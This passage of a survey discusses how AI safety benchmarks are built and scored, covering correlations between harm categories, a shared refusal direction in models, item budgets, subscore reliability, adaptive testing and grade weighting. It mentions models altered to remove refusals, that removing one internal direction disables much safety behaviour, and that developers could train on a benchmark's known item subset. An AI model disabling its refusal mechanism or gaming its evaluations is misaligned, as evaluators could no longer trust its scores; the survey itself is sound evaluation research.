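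Adding a category can also increase breadth by measuring something other than safety. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) analysed 100 open models on 16 benchmarks, ten of them from a safety suite, without telling the software what each benchmark was meant to measure. It found two main dimensions, which Ai2 identified as safety and general reasoning. Most tests of harmful requests were associated with the safety dimension. But scores on BBQ, a test of social bias, had a correlation of 0.85 with reasoning and almost none with safety. Adding BBQ to a set of refusal tests would therefore increase the set's empirical breadth, partly by measuring how well models work out who did what in a short story. The models all date from March 2025 or earlier, and Ai2 warns that other benchmarks could produce other dimensions.

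*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) also found one strong common tendency, in the much narrower subject of biology. It tested 52 models on 542 prompts, including 398 that models should not answer for ordinary users. One component, which reflects how often a model refuses, accounted for 61% of the variance. The next largest, at 10%, was related to how practical or conceptual the prompts were. Anthropic's models tended to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones, unlike recent models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. So after overall strictness, the most important difference between models was related to how practical or conceptual a question was, rather than to the benchmark's biological themes.

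Other long lists shrink before any analysis of correlations begins. Petri is an auditing tool from Anthropic in which one model holds conversations with the model under test and another scores the transcripts on 38 dimensions, such as cooperation with misuse or sycophancy. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, applied it to models of various sizes, including versions altered to stop refusing:

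| Behaviour of the dimension | Number of dimensions |
|---|---|
| Never registered anything | 13 |
| Registered something in fewer than 5% of transcripts | 8 |
| Registered more often, but hardly separated the models | 3 |
| Separated altered from unaltered models, small from large ones, or both | 14 |

Among the 14 active dimensions, one component explained 52.7% of the variance, four together explained 80%, and six explained 90%. Four of the 14 dimensions responded only to model size, and the other ten responded to the removal of refusals.

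These figures come from a narrow test. The models all belonged to one family, Qwen3.5, and the conversations came from a single set of Norwegian scenarios, in which many of the behaviours may have had no chance to arise. Petri's 38 dimensions also differ from ordinary categories because the judge scores the same conversation on all of them. A judge that rated a response poorly overall might lower its scores on several dimensions at once, which would make the dimensions look more alike than they are.

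Any such result can be unreliable when it comes from a small group of models. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of tests for AI agents, one component explained 48.7% of the variance across 18 models. Using the models' ranks instead of their raw scores reduced this to 40.8%, and in a parallel analysis no component was larger than chance would produce. The researchers therefore didn't infer a common safety factor, even though a share of 40% or more might look convincing on its own.

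### Why HarmBench and MultiJail give different answers

Two analyses of harmful requests appear to contradict each other. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, rejected the idea that one factor explains models' results on HarmBench. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* concluded that safety on MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts in ten languages, has essentially one dimension.

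Stewart and colleagues used published results for 81 models on 398 HarmBench items. They hid a fifth of the responses at a time and checked how well different statistical models predicted them. The table shows the average error, measured as log-loss, where lower is better.

| Assumption about the items | Error on hidden responses |
|---|---|
| One factor (the strongest version in the main comparison) | 0.322 |
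| Three factors, by form of request: standard, contextual and copyright | 0.258 |
| Seven factors, by subject, such as cybercrime or misinformation | 0.255 |

An error of 0.322 corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 72% for the actual outcomes, and an error of 0.258 to about 77%. One factor is clearly too few. But dividing the items into seven subjects predicts hardly any better than dividing them into three forms, with a gap of 0.003 that is smaller than the variation between splits of the data. If HarmBench's subject categories each captured a distinct weakness, they should have had a larger advantage.

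Of the three forms, standard items ask directly for harmful help, contextual items put the request in a longer scenario, and copyright items ask for protected text such as song lyrics. The standard and contextual factors correlate at 0.785, but the copyright factor correlates with them at only 0.451 and 0.603. Stewart and colleagues suggest that copyright results depend largely on what a model memorised in training. A model that hasn't memorised the lyrics can't reproduce them, even if it doesn't refuse. Ai2 also found HarmBench's copyright questions much less aligned with safety than the rest.

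Without the copyright items, two factors still predicted better than one in all five splits, but only by 0.278 to 0.293. Stewart and colleagues caution that this gain doesn't establish two separate kinds of refusal. The copyright result may also be unreliable, because the wording of the judge's instructions can change copyright scores far more than scores in other HarmBench categories. Stewart and colleagues did not repeat the analysis with HarmBench's original scoring system.

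For MultiJail, the largest eigenvalue was 7.37 times the next largest, above the ratio of 3 that the researchers required before treating the data as one-dimensional.

Part of the disagreement comes from differences in which items the benchmarks include. MultiJail has 18 categories, including theft, terrorism and self-harm, but none for copyright, which is the most distinctive part of HarmBench.

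The studies also differ in the models they tested. The 61 configurations in the MultiJail study are versions of 16 base models, mostly with different randomness settings, and versions of the same model behave almost identically. Sixteen of the configurations are from xAI's Grok family. Their failure rates ranged from 5.3% to 28.1%, while no other configuration exceeded 11.8%. If the least safe Grok models fail more often in most categories, as their overall failure rates suggest, they would make all the categories correlate. The HarmBench study tested more models and did not repeat each one at several randomness settings.

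Stewart and colleagues also worked at the level of individual items, testing whether additional factors improve predictions, which even a modest factor can do. The eigenvalue ratio instead shows whether one factor is much larger than the next. As a rough comparison, the correlations among the three HarmBench factors (0.785, 0.451 and 0.603) produce eigenvalues of about 2.24, 0.57 and 0.19, so the ratio of the first to the second is about 3.9. By that standard, the three factors that led Stewart and colleagues to reject a single dimension would also count as one-dimensional, with an ED of about 1.7.

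The MultiJail result is also weaker on XSafety, another multilingual benchmark, where the ratio fell to 3.31, just above the threshold. Some of this drop may be noise, since the researchers collected ten responses per prompt for MultiJail but only one for XSafety.

The two studies are therefore compatible. Models differ mainly in how readily they refuse harmful requests overall, and they also differ in smaller ways that depend on the form of the request and on whether the test measures refusal.

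### A shared refusal mechanism

One explanation for the dominant factor is that a model uses the same internal process to refuse every kind of harmful request. The MultiJail paper cites *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) as independent support for a shared mechanism. A direction is a particular pattern in the long lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent information. If refusing to help with fraud and refusing to help with weapons both depend on the same direction, a model in which that direction is weak should do badly in both categories.

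Correlations between category scores across models can't by themselves show that the categories share a mechanism inside each model. If every model had a completely separate mechanism for each type of harm, a developer that invested heavily in safety would probably train all of them well, and a developer that didn't would neglect them all, so the scores would correlate just as strongly. Factor analysis describes how models differ from one another, so showing that a mechanism is shared would require evidence from inside the models.

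Changing a model's internals gives more direct evidence. Gautam and colleagues compared ordinary models with versions whose refusal direction had been removed. When their largest local model served as both questioner and judge, a randomly chosen run of an ordinary model scored safer than a run of its altered version at least 98% of the time. So removing one direction had a large effect on overall safety scores. But the test used only eight scenarios, so it doesn't show that the direction controls refusal equally in every category.

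There is also evidence that more than one direction is involved. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* cites Pan and colleagues (2025) and Wollschläger and colleagues (2026), who identified further, less dominant directions. The researchers suggest these are consistent with the gaps that remain in specific types of harm. Failures that don't involve refusal, such as false beliefs or memorised lyrics, presumably have other causes.

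If models' safe behavior depends mostly on a mechanism shared across categories, an attack that disables it should cause more failures in many categories at once, and a few categories would be enough to detect this. More categories would be most useful where safe behavior depends on something else.

### When correlated categories are still needed

When two categories have a correlation of 0.9, dropping one is often reasonable for ranking a fixed group of models, but much riskier for finding out what those models will do.

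Correlation does not reflect how high the scores are. Suppose three models give unsafe responses to 1%, 2% and 3% of fraud prompts, and to 10%, 20% and 30% of weapons prompts. The correlation is 1 and the ED is 1, so the weapons category adds no independent difference between the models. But a buyer who saw only the fraud scores would not know that the models fail ten times as often on weapons prompts.

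Even when two categories have a correlation of 0.9, a model's unsafe rate in one can differ by several percentage points from the rate predicted from the other. If unsafe rates in each category have a standard deviation of 10 points across models, the prediction error has a standard deviation of 10 × √(1 − 0.81), or 4.4 points. About a third of models would be further than that from their predicted rate. Differences of a few points may not change a ranking much, but they could determine whether a model meets a limit of 5%.

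Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with the three models that had similar overall unsafe rates on DiagSafe. On suicide and self-harm, DeepSeek-V4-Pro was unsafe 20.1% of the time and Kimi-K2.6 13.0%. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive risks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the lowest rate of the three, at 13.7%, and the highest was 18.8%. MiniMax-M3 had the highest rate on intellectual property. Broad categories also hid some gaps. The three models were within 0.3 percentage points of each other on crime and violence, but up to 8.3 points apart on its animal welfare subcategory.

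Comparing models with similar totals is a sensible way to look for such profiles, because it largely removes the common tendency. But many of these gaps could be due to chance. DiagSafe has an average of 317 prompts per broad category. With that many prompts, two models with the same true unsafe rate of 20% would differ by more than about 6 percentage points one time in twenty, if their responses were independent. Three models and 11 broad categories allow 33 comparisons, so chance alone could easily produce one or two gaps this large. For a category with 42 prompts, the threshold rises to 17 points, which is more than the 14-point gap that Li and colleagues found for radiological and nuclear risks.

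MultiJail gives firmer evidence that models have different profiles, because each configuration produced about 31,500 responses. When the 18 categories are ranked by how often each configuration failed in them, the agreement between the rankings is 0.465 on a scale from 0 to 1, equivalent to an average rank correlation of about 0.46 between two configurations. Nearly all configurations did best on requests for personal information, but the rank of bullying and harassment varied widely. So even on the benchmark with the strongest single factor, one model's weakest categories are only a moderate guide to another's.

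Correlations also depend on which models researchers include. Sha and Zhao found that scores on a mathematics test and a test of multistep reasoning had a correlation of −0.64 across 188 well-known models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, but about +0.5 across all 4,576 models. Differences in size explain much of the reversal, since larger models tend to do better on both tests. Breadth also varied with the strength of the models. When Sha and Zhao sorted all the models by overall score and analysed 500 at a time, ED fell from 2.65 among the weakest to 1.40 among fairly strong models, then rose to 2.52 among the strongest.

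Safety scores could change in the same way, and dropping a category might contribute. Suppose scores on harassment and threats correlate strongly because developers train against both. If a widely used benchmark stopped testing threats, a developer under pressure to improve its score could neglect them, and the correlation would weaken without anyone noticing. Past correlations can't show that a category will remain redundant once developers know that nobody is measuring it.

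Finally, studies of how models differ leave out items on which the models differ little or not at all. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed every item that all their models passed or all failed. Stewart and colleagues set aside three other sets of harmful prompts because the models passed 92% to 94% of them on average. Both decisions are correct for factor analysis, but a prompt that every current model refuses is still useful for testing the next model, especially if a failure could cause great harm.

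The items that nearly every model fails can matter even more. Marshall and colleagues found one theme among BioTIER's most dangerous topics, left unnamed for safety reasons, that most of the 52 models answered every time. Even for the four models that refused dangerous prompts most reliably, it accounted for 42% to 45% of the prompts that each wrongly answered. Because most models behave identically on this theme, it adds little to the differences between them. An evaluator choosing categories by empirical breadth might well remove it, even though it is the most serious gap the benchmark uncovered.

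## More categories or more items per category under a fixed budget

People have to write each prompt, run it on every model and check the verdicts, so most benchmarks can include only a limited number of items. If that number can't grow, adding a category leaves fewer items for the existing ones. This can make the ranking of models by overall score more reliable, but it makes the score for each category less reliable.

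### The same 1,000 items in 10 or 100 categories

The worked example of generalizability theory had 10 categories of 100 items, with variance components of 0.004 for models, 0.002 for the model-by-category interaction and 0.12 for the residual. Suppose the designers instead spread the 1,000 items over 100 categories of 10. The residual term in the relative error stays at 0.12/1,000 = 0.00012 because the total number of items is the same. The interaction term falls from 0.002/10 = 0.0002 to 0.002/100 = 0.00002, but only if the new categories are drawn at random from all the harms that matter. The table shows the composite's generalizability coefficient under three assumptions.

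| What the 100 categories are | 10 categories of 100 | 100 categories of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh random draws | 0.004/0.00432 = 0.926 | 0.004/0.00414 = 0.966 |
| Parts of the old ten | 0.004/0.00432 = 0.926 | 0.004/0.00432 = 0.926 |
| A fixed list, with no wider universe | 0.0042/0.00432 = 0.972 | 0.00402/0.00414 = 0.971 |

With fresh draws, the gain comes entirely from averaging each model's particular strengths and weaknesses over more kinds of harm. The first categories added provide most of that gain, so 1,000 categories of one item each would raise the coefficient only from 0.966 to 0.970.

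If the designers divide each old category into ten parts and keep the same prompts, every model's overall score stays the same, so the score's reliability does too. Entering 100 into the formula as the number of categories would still give 0.966, which would be wrong. Adding new categories that are related to the old ones would give a reliability between the original value and 0.966.

With a fixed list, the interaction counts as part of what the benchmark measures, so the number of categories hardly affects the coefficient.

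Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, found the first pattern in HELM, an older capability benchmark with 16 core scenarios and about 65,000 examples. They repeatedly drew random sets of scenarios or examples and checked how much the ranking of 37 models changed. Choosing different scenarios often changed the ranking, but using a tenth of the examples in each scenario gave nearly the same one. They therefore advise evaluators who need to save money to cut examples rather than scenarios. HELM's scenarios are separate tasks, such as summarizing news and answering questions, so they are closer to independent samples than subcategories split from a single hazard category would be.

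### More cases or more questions in medical examinations

Medical educators have long argued about a similar choice: whether an exam should include more cases or more questions about each case. A case, such as a patient with shortness of breath, corresponds to a category, and a question about it corresponds to an item.

Van der Vleuten and Schuwirth (2005), in *Assessing professional competence*, argue for sampling widely, because a candidate's performance depends heavily on the content of the problem. They report that the reliability of short written cases rises from 0.32 after one hour of testing to 0.79 after eight, and that of a circuit of simulated patients rises from 0.54 to 0.90. They warn that the figures for each kind of examination come from a single study. Schuwirth and van der Vleuten (2020), in *A history of assessment in medical education*, repeat the argument that how somebody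 solves one problem is a poor guide to how they will solve another.

Some examinations have far too few cases to be reliable. *The reliability of the College of Intensive Care Medicine* reports a reliability coefficient of 0.42 for an Australian and New Zealand examination with two bedside cases, and projects that it would take 11 cases to exceed 0.8. But this kind of projection treats the whole case as the unit, so it can't show whether asking more questions about each case would also help.

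Norman, Bordage and colleagues (2006), in *How specific is case specificity?*, separated the two effects using three Canadian examinations of about 35 written cases each, taken by 6,342 graduating medical students. The average variance component was 0.1106 for the interaction between students and questions within cases, and 0.0195 for the interaction between students and cases. About 80% of the error came from questions within cases. For a fixed amount of examination time, predicted reliability was lowest with one question per case (0.541) and highest with two or three (0.579). Kreiter and Bergus, in *Case Specificity*, ask whether the supposed effect of cases is real or an artefact of measurement.

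In the benchmark example, spreading a fixed number of items over more categories never hurts the composite. Norman and colleagues' result differs because they fixed the examination time instead. Students have to read a case before they can answer questions about it, so a second question on the same case takes less time than a question on a new one.

Stanford AIMS Lab treats such choices as an optimization: assign a cost to each condition, then find the design with the highest coefficient for the money. If every category has a setup cost on top of the cost of its items, minimizing the relative error gives:

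best number of items per category = √( (cost of a category / cost of an item) × var(pi:c) / var(pc) )

In the Canadian examinations, the ratio of the two components is 0.1106/0.0195, or about 5.7. If reading a case took as long as answering one question, the best number of questions per case would be √5.7, or about 2.4, which agrees with the result of two or three.

In the benchmark example, the ratio is 0.12/0.002 = 60. A model has no case to read, but people have to define each new category, write a standard for judging it and perhaps hire experts. If that costs as much as ten prompts, the best number of prompts per category is √(60 × 10), or about 24. If it costs as much as 100 prompts, the best number is about 77. Under the formula, one prompt per category is best only when a new category costs nothing.

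Variance components are easy to misread when making this choice. Park, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Acceptability of the 8-case objective structured clinical examination of medical students*, analysed a Korean examination with the same p × (i:c) design as the benchmark example. On the first day, 111 students each saw eight cases with a total of 163 items. The student-by-case interaction made up only 2.6% of the variance in single scores, and the residual made up 42.6%. Most of the rest came from differences in item difficulty. Park and colleagues concluded that adding items to each case, rather than adding cases, could further improve reliability.

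But the error in a student's overall score depends on these components after averaging. The interaction contributes 2.60/8 = 0.33 and the residual 42.58/163 = 0.26, so the interaction is the larger source of error. Doubling the items in each case would raise the coefficient from 0.71 to 0.76. Doubling the number of cases instead, while keeping the items per case unchanged, would use the same total number of items and raise it to 0.83.

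Cost may still justify the recommendation. Park and colleagues estimated that two more cases would have required 32 more physician examiners and eight more people trained to play patients. They also point out that some cases have only so many useful questions, and that padding them would make the test less valid. A narrow safety category can also run out of useful prompts. Once designers have written the obvious requests for help with one crime, further prompts may be little more than rewordings.

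### When a category score is worth reporting

These calculations all concern the overall score. A buyer who wants to know how a model handles fraud needs the fraud score, which is much less reliable when the category has fewer items.

The variance of the models' true scores in a category is the sum of the model and interaction components, 0.004 + 0.002 = 0.006. The error variance is 0.12 divided by the number of items in the category. To say that a model is unusually weak on fraud, however, an evaluator has to compare its fraud score with its own average, after adjusting for how hard fraud is for all the models. Only the interaction component, 0.002, contributes true variance to that difference.

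| Quantity | 100 items per category | 10 items per category |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of a category score | 0.006/(0.006 + 0.0012) = 0.83 | 0.006/(0.006 + 0.012) = 0.33 |
| Reliability of the departure from the model's average | 0.002/(0.002 + 0.0012) = 0.63 | 0.002/(0.002 + 0.012) = 0.14 |
| Smallest clear difference between two models | 9.6 points | 30 points |

The last row uses the 95% level. A category score would need 80 items to reach a reliability of 0.8, and a departure would need 240. At 240 items per category, a budget of 1,000 items would cover four categories.

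*When Can Subscores Have Value?* (Haberman, 2008) proposed guidelines for deciding when such scores are worth having in educational testing. The guidelines are based on the mean squared error, the average squared distance between an estimate and the true value. An examiner could estimate a student's true science score from the science questions alone, or predict it from the total test score. The science score adds information only if the estimate from the science questions has the smaller error. In practice, this means comparing the science score's reliability with the share of variance in true science scores that the total can predict.

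Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman (2011), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores*, applied the rule to a test for prospective teachers with 30 questions in each of four subjects. Mathematics passed, with 0.85 for its own score and 0.76 for the total. Science failed, with 0.72 for its own score and 0.79 for the total. Reading and social studies also failed. The total score was therefore a better guide to a candidate's science knowledge than the science score, even though most of the total came from other subjects.

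The same rule applies to the benchmark example. The squared correlation between the composite and the true category scores is the share of variance in those scores that the composite can predict. With 10 categories, it is 0.0042²/(0.006 × 0.00432) = 0.68, which is less than the 0.83 from a category's own 100 items. With 100 categories, it is 0.65, about twice the 0.33 from a category's own ten items. Someone who wanted to know how a model handles harassment would therefore learn more from its overall unsafe rate, adjusted for the difficulty of the harassment category, than from ten prompts about harassment. The composite and a category's own items predict about equally well with 25 categories of 40 items each.

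Sinharay (2010), in *When Can Subscores Be Expected To Have Added Value?*, surveyed 25 educational tests and found that 16 had no subject score that met this standard. In simulations, a subject score needed roughly 20 questions to meet it, and its correlation with the other subjects had to be below about 0.85 after correction for measurement error. The categories in the benchmark example correlate at 0.004/0.006 = 0.67, well below that limit, but each category needs twice as many items because single responses are noisier.

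Sinharay and colleagues also show how subject scores based on ten questions mislead people. They split the teachers' test's mathematics and science questions into three roughly equivalent forms, each with ten questions per subject. Of the 6,035 people who scored in about the lowest quarter in science on one form, 34% scored above that cutoff on another form and 49% on the third. Another 373 people scored 7 out of 10 in science and 5 in mathematics on one form. Only about half of them did better in science than in mathematics on either of the other forms.

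Short scales can be reliable if they measure something narrow. In one personality inventory that Sinharay and colleagues cite, the scales for 30 traits had eight questions each and an average reliability of 0.75. Educational subjects are broader, so their questions have less in common. By analogy, ten prompts about a single kind of phishing email might give a fairly reliable score, but it would be weak evidence of how a model handles fraud as a whole.

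The rule also needs accurate estimates of reliability and correlation. *Added Value of Subscores* (2026) points out that the rule doesn't account for sampling variability, which matters especially in benchmark studies because they include few models.

*Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (Sharma, Nadela and Matteson, 2026) examines which of 29 models correctly answered each of 428 text-only multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a capability benchmark of expert-level questions in eight subject groups. If the subjects measured different abilities, questions in the same subject should have had similar patterns of right and wrong answers across models. But subject labels explained only 3.5% of the variation in the three main components of these patterns. In data simulated with a single ability, they explained 3.1% on average, so the result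 is no more than chance would produce.

Sharma and colleagues checked whether their method could have found real differences with so few models by simulating subjects that fell into two or three groups with separate abilities. The method detected the groups 79% of the time when the abilities correlated at 0.8, but only about a third of the time when they correlated at 0.9, so small differences between subjects remain possible.

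One result does suggest that the subjects differ. When Sharma and colleagues ranked the models separately in each subject, the median correlation between two subjects' rankings was 0.43. A single ability would have given about 0.68, and fewer than 1% of the simulations with a single ability gave a value as low as 0.43. This is hard to reconcile with the question patterns, where abilities distinct enough to produce 0.43 in the simulations would almost certainly have shown up too. The real subjects may differ in a way that the simulated groups didn't capture, or the correlation may be low by chance, since Sharma and colleagues calculated four statistics.

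Noise alone can lower the expected value of such correlations from 1 to 0.68. This analysis had 18 questions in engineering, 22 in chemistry and 26 in physics, and Sharma and colleagues didn't interpret the separate ability estimates for these subjects. If a model ranked third in physics and tenth in chemistry, a reader could easily mistake noise for a particular weakness in chemistry.

### Rare failures and false alarms

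Developers often hope to see no failures at all in categories such as weapons. If a model's true failure rate in a category is f and the prompts are independent random draws, the chance that it passes all n of them is (1 − f)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still give a perfect result 5% of the time is:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate after no observed failures. For large n, it is close to 3/n.

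| Prompts, all passed | Upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of missing a true failure rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 90% |
| 18 | 15% | 83% |
| 100 | 3% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | under 0.01% |

AIR-Bench's 314 narrowest categories average 18 prompts each. With that few, a model could fail on one in seven requests of a certain kind and still plausibly get a perfect score. The evidence is weaker still if rewordings of the same request tend to succeed or fail together, because each narrow category has only about six base prompts. If a model passed six independent prompts, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be 39%.

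Ruling out a failure rate above 1% takes 299 prompts without a failure. Doing that for all 314 categories would take about 94,000 prompts, more than 16 times as many as AIR-Bench has. Testing 299 prompts per category would still not rule out a failure that occurs once in a thousand requests. The calculation also assumes that the judge never mistakes a harmful response for a safe one.

A perfect overall score doesn't rule out a high failure rate in one category. If a model passes all 1,000 prompts in a benchmark spread evenly over 100 categories, its average failure rate is probably below 0.3%. But a model that fails on 26% of requests in one category and never in the other 99 has an average failure rate of only 0.26%, and just ten of the prompts would test the category where it fails.

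Many small categories also produce false alarms. Suppose an evaluator compares two equally safe models in all 314 categories and reports every difference that is significant at the 5% level. On average, 314 × 0.05 ≈ 16 categories would show a difference by chance. With 12 categories, the expected number is 0.6. A leaderboard of 20 equally safe models has 190 pairs, so it would produce nearly 3,000 false alarms across 314 categories.

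The average number of false alarms is the same even if category scores are correlated, though the false alarms then tend to come in clusters. Exact tests on very small categories may produce somewhat fewer, since a score out of 18 can take only 19 values.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. The evaluator would then report a difference only if the chance of seeing one so large between equally safe models were below 0.016%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm among the 314 categories below 5%, but it makes real weaknesses very hard to find. With the residual component of 0.12 and 18 prompts per category, the smallest difference the evaluator would report rises from about 23 percentage points to about 44.

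For safety, missing a real weakness may be worse than investigating a false one. An evaluator could therefore use the 314 scores as a screening test and write new prompts for the categories that look bad. Testing 16 of these categories with 100 new prompts each would take 1,600 prompts, compared with 31,400 for all 314. The evaluator would have to base the conclusion on the new prompts alone, because categories selected for their bad scores are likely to look worse than they are. Screening would also miss any weakness that didn't show up in a category's original 18 prompts.

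### Spending more where it matters

Designers can give some categories more items than others. Perlitz and colleagues suggest using more examples in datasets where models are harder to tell apart. A standard result from survey sampling is that allocating items in proportion to the standard deviation of single responses in each category gives the most precise estimate of an average over equally important categories.

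Suppose a model gives unsafe responses to 50% of prompts in five categories and 2% in five others. The standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.14, so the best division of 1,000 items is about 156 for each of the first five categories and 44 for each of the others. This reduces the standard error of the overall unsafe rate to 1.01 percentage points, from 1.16 with 100 items per category.

Allocating by variance achieves that modest gain by giving the fewest prompts to categories where failures are rare. If the model passed every prompt in one of these categories, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 6.6% with 44 prompts, compared with 3% with 100. Many of the most dangerous topics, such as biological weapons, may be in this group because developers have trained models to refuse requests about them.

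Designers can instead allocate prompts by severity. In the example with ten categories, they could give 299 prompts to weapons, enough to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1% after a perfect result, and divide the remaining 701 among the other nine. If the composite still weights each category equally, its coefficient falls only from 0.926 to 0.921. The other categories get about 78 prompts each instead of 100, so the upper bound on their failure rates after a perfect result rises from 3% to 3.8%. The difficult part is agreeing on which harms are severe enough to get the extra prompts.

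### Borrowing information from other categories

Statistical pooling can improve estimates of category scores without new prompts. A hierarchical model treats an AI model's category scores as related and pulls each noisy score towards the value predicted from the other categories, moving it further when the category has fewer items. Stanford AIMS Lab notes that the random effects in generalizability theory already have this form, with the variance components setting how widely the analyst expects true scores to vary.

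For example, suppose a model has an overall unsafe rate of 20% but a rate of 50% in a category of average difficulty, a departure of 30 percentage points. With ten prompts in the category, the reliability of the departure is 0.14, so the pooled estimate keeps about 4 of those points, and the category's estimated true rate is about 24%. With 100 prompts, the reliability is 0.63 and the estimate is about 39%.

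With ten items per category, pooled estimates account for 70% of the variance in true category scores, compared with 33% for the raw scores. But the overall score alone accounts for 65%. Most of the improvement comes from moving each category score close to the overall score, so the benchmark still provides little information about differences between categories.

Educational testers use a similar method, combining a subject score with the total. Sinharay and colleagues report that this raised the figure for the science score on the teachers' test from 0.72 to 0.83. They acknowledge that the public may dislike a reading score that depends partly on writing. A regulator might object more strongly to a weapons score that looks better because the model does well on harassment.

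Pooling also assumes that an extreme score is probably noise. This is usually right when categories have few items, but it can hide a model's one serious weakness, which is what a safety evaluator most wants to catch. Publishing the raw count next to the pooled estimate would at least let readers see that five of ten responses were unsafe.

### Choosing items adaptively

Adaptive testing saves items by choosing each prompt according to how the model responded to earlier ones. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, tried it on six safety benchmarks. Their method gives each model a single safety ability, θ, and each item two values: its difficulty, b, and its discrimination, a, which is how sharply the item separates safer models from less safe ones. If P is the probability of a safe response, the information an item provides about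 a model is:

information = a² × P × (1 − P)

At each step, the program picks the item that gives the most information at its current estimate of θ, then updates the estimate. An item gives the most information when its discrimination is high and the model is about equally likely to pass or fail.

Spagliardi and colleagues estimated the item values from one group of models and tested the method on ten others, repeating this over many random splits of the models. On AIR-Bench, six adaptively selected items out of 5,694 gave a rank correlation of 0.91 with the full benchmark. Six random items gave about 0.73, but 38 random items gave 0.93, almost the same as adaptive selection. So a few dozen prompts can rank these models nearly as well as the full set of prompts across all 314 categories.

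The method didn't always help. On HarmBench, 17 random items worked as well as 17 chosen by the method. On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test with 11,435 items, random selection reached a correlation of 0.9 with about 556 items, while adaptive selection reached only 0.82 with 3,000. Spagliardi and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes safety is a single trait, which may not be true.

Adaptive testing also requires many models to answer the full benchmark first, so that evaluators can estimate the item values. The AIR-Bench data contained about 467,000 responses from 82 models. This initial work is easier to justify if evaluators will test many more models with the same items. A fixed subset of informative items is simpler to reuse, and on AIR-Bench it also cut the number of items by more than 99%, but a developer who learned which prompts were in the subset could train a model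 on them.

The item values hold only for the models that supplied the data. When all of them respond safely to a prompt, or all of them fail, P × (1 − P) is close to zero, so the program would tend to skip that prompt. It would also tend to skip the dangerous theme in BioTIER that most models answered every time. Six prompts can cover at most six of AIR-Bench's 314 categories, so they could reproduce a model's full-benchmark rank without testing it on the other 308.

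## How added categories change the overall score

Adding a category can change a model's overall score even if the benchmark gains no prompts and the model responds exactly as before. Whether this happens depends on how the designers combine the categories.

### Four ways to combine categories

An average over all responses weights each category by its number of prompts. An average of the category scores gives each category the same weight. Designers can also set the weights by how severe the harm is or how often users make such requests, or they can report only the category with the highest unsafe rate.

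| Rule | Splitting a category, with the same prompts | Adding a category, with new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Average over items | No change | The new topic's weight is its share of the prompts |
| Equal average over categories | The split topic gains weight | Every old category loses some weight |
| Weights for severity or exposure | No change if the parts share the old weight | The designers have to choose a weight |
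| Worst category | Same or worse | Same or worse |

Suppose a benchmark has ten equally weighted categories and its designers split privacy into five. Five of the 14 categories are now about privacy, so privacy's weight rises from 10% to 36%, even though no items were added. Model A gives unsafe responses to 30% of privacy prompts and 10% of all others, while model B gives unsafe responses to 14% of prompts on every topic. Before the split, A looks safer because its overall unsafe rate is 12%, compared with 14% for B. After the split, if A's rate is 30% in all five privacy categories, its overall rate rises to 17.1% and B looks safer.

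This effect could be large in AIR-Bench. Privacy and discrimination are two of its 16 second-level categories, but they contain 132 of the 314 narrowest ones. Averaging the category scores equally would give these two topics 12.5% of the weight at the second level and 42% at the narrowest. Zeng and colleagues calculate each category's score by averaging over its prompts, and the results files from Stanford (2024) include separate tables for all four levels. The benchmark's main score instead pools all the responses, so the two topics' weight depends on how many prompts they have. Because the designers wrote prompts for every narrow category, a topic with many subdivisions tends to have a large share of the prompts.

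Averaging in stages limits the problem. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform from the Qatar Computing Research Institute that runs 46 tests grouped into nine "services", such as hallucination, privacy and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts meant to defeat a model's safeguards). The platform averages the tests within each service and then averages the nine services equally, so an eighth hallucination test would leave hallucination's weight at one ninth. But the service for robustness to unusual writing styles has only one test, which counts seven times as much as each of the seven hallucination tests. Each test's weight therefore depends on how the designers group the tests into services.

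Exposure weights avoid this because the shares of the parts always add up to the share of the whole, but they also need a severity weight. In the WildChat conversations that Yu and colleagues cite, sexual content is about 118 times as common as self-harm. The two topics would therefore count equally only if designers judged a failure on self-harm to be about 118 times as serious as a failure on sexual content. An equal average implies this ratio without requiring anyone to defend it, though few people would agree on it.

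### How AILuminate turns hazard results into a grade

AILuminate grades each hazard in the same way as the whole benchmark, by comparing the percentage of violating responses with that of the reference built from two small open models. Only the top grade depends on the percentage alone. Ghosh and colleagues give these thresholds for version 1.0:

| Grade | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of responses violating |
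| Very Good | At most 0.5 times the reference |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference |
| Poor | 3 times the reference or more |

Splitting a hazard without adding prompts would leave the overall grade unchanged, but adding a thirteenth hazard with 1,000 new prompts could change it. If the reference has a violation rate of 2% and a model has 2.8%, the ratio is 1.4 and the model is graded Good. If the model then violates on 8% of the new prompts and the reference on 2%, the model's overall rate rises to 3.2%, the ratio becomes 1.6 and the grade drops to Fair. But if both violate on 10% of the new prompts, the ratio falls to about 1.3, because a hazard that is equally hard for both brings a model that is worse than the reference closer to it.

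Good results can also offset bad ones in the overall grade. Suppose the reference has a rate of 2% in every hazard, and a model has 1% in 11 hazards and 12% in indiscriminate weapons. The model's overall rate is 1.9%, so its overall grade is Good, even though its weapons grade is Poor.

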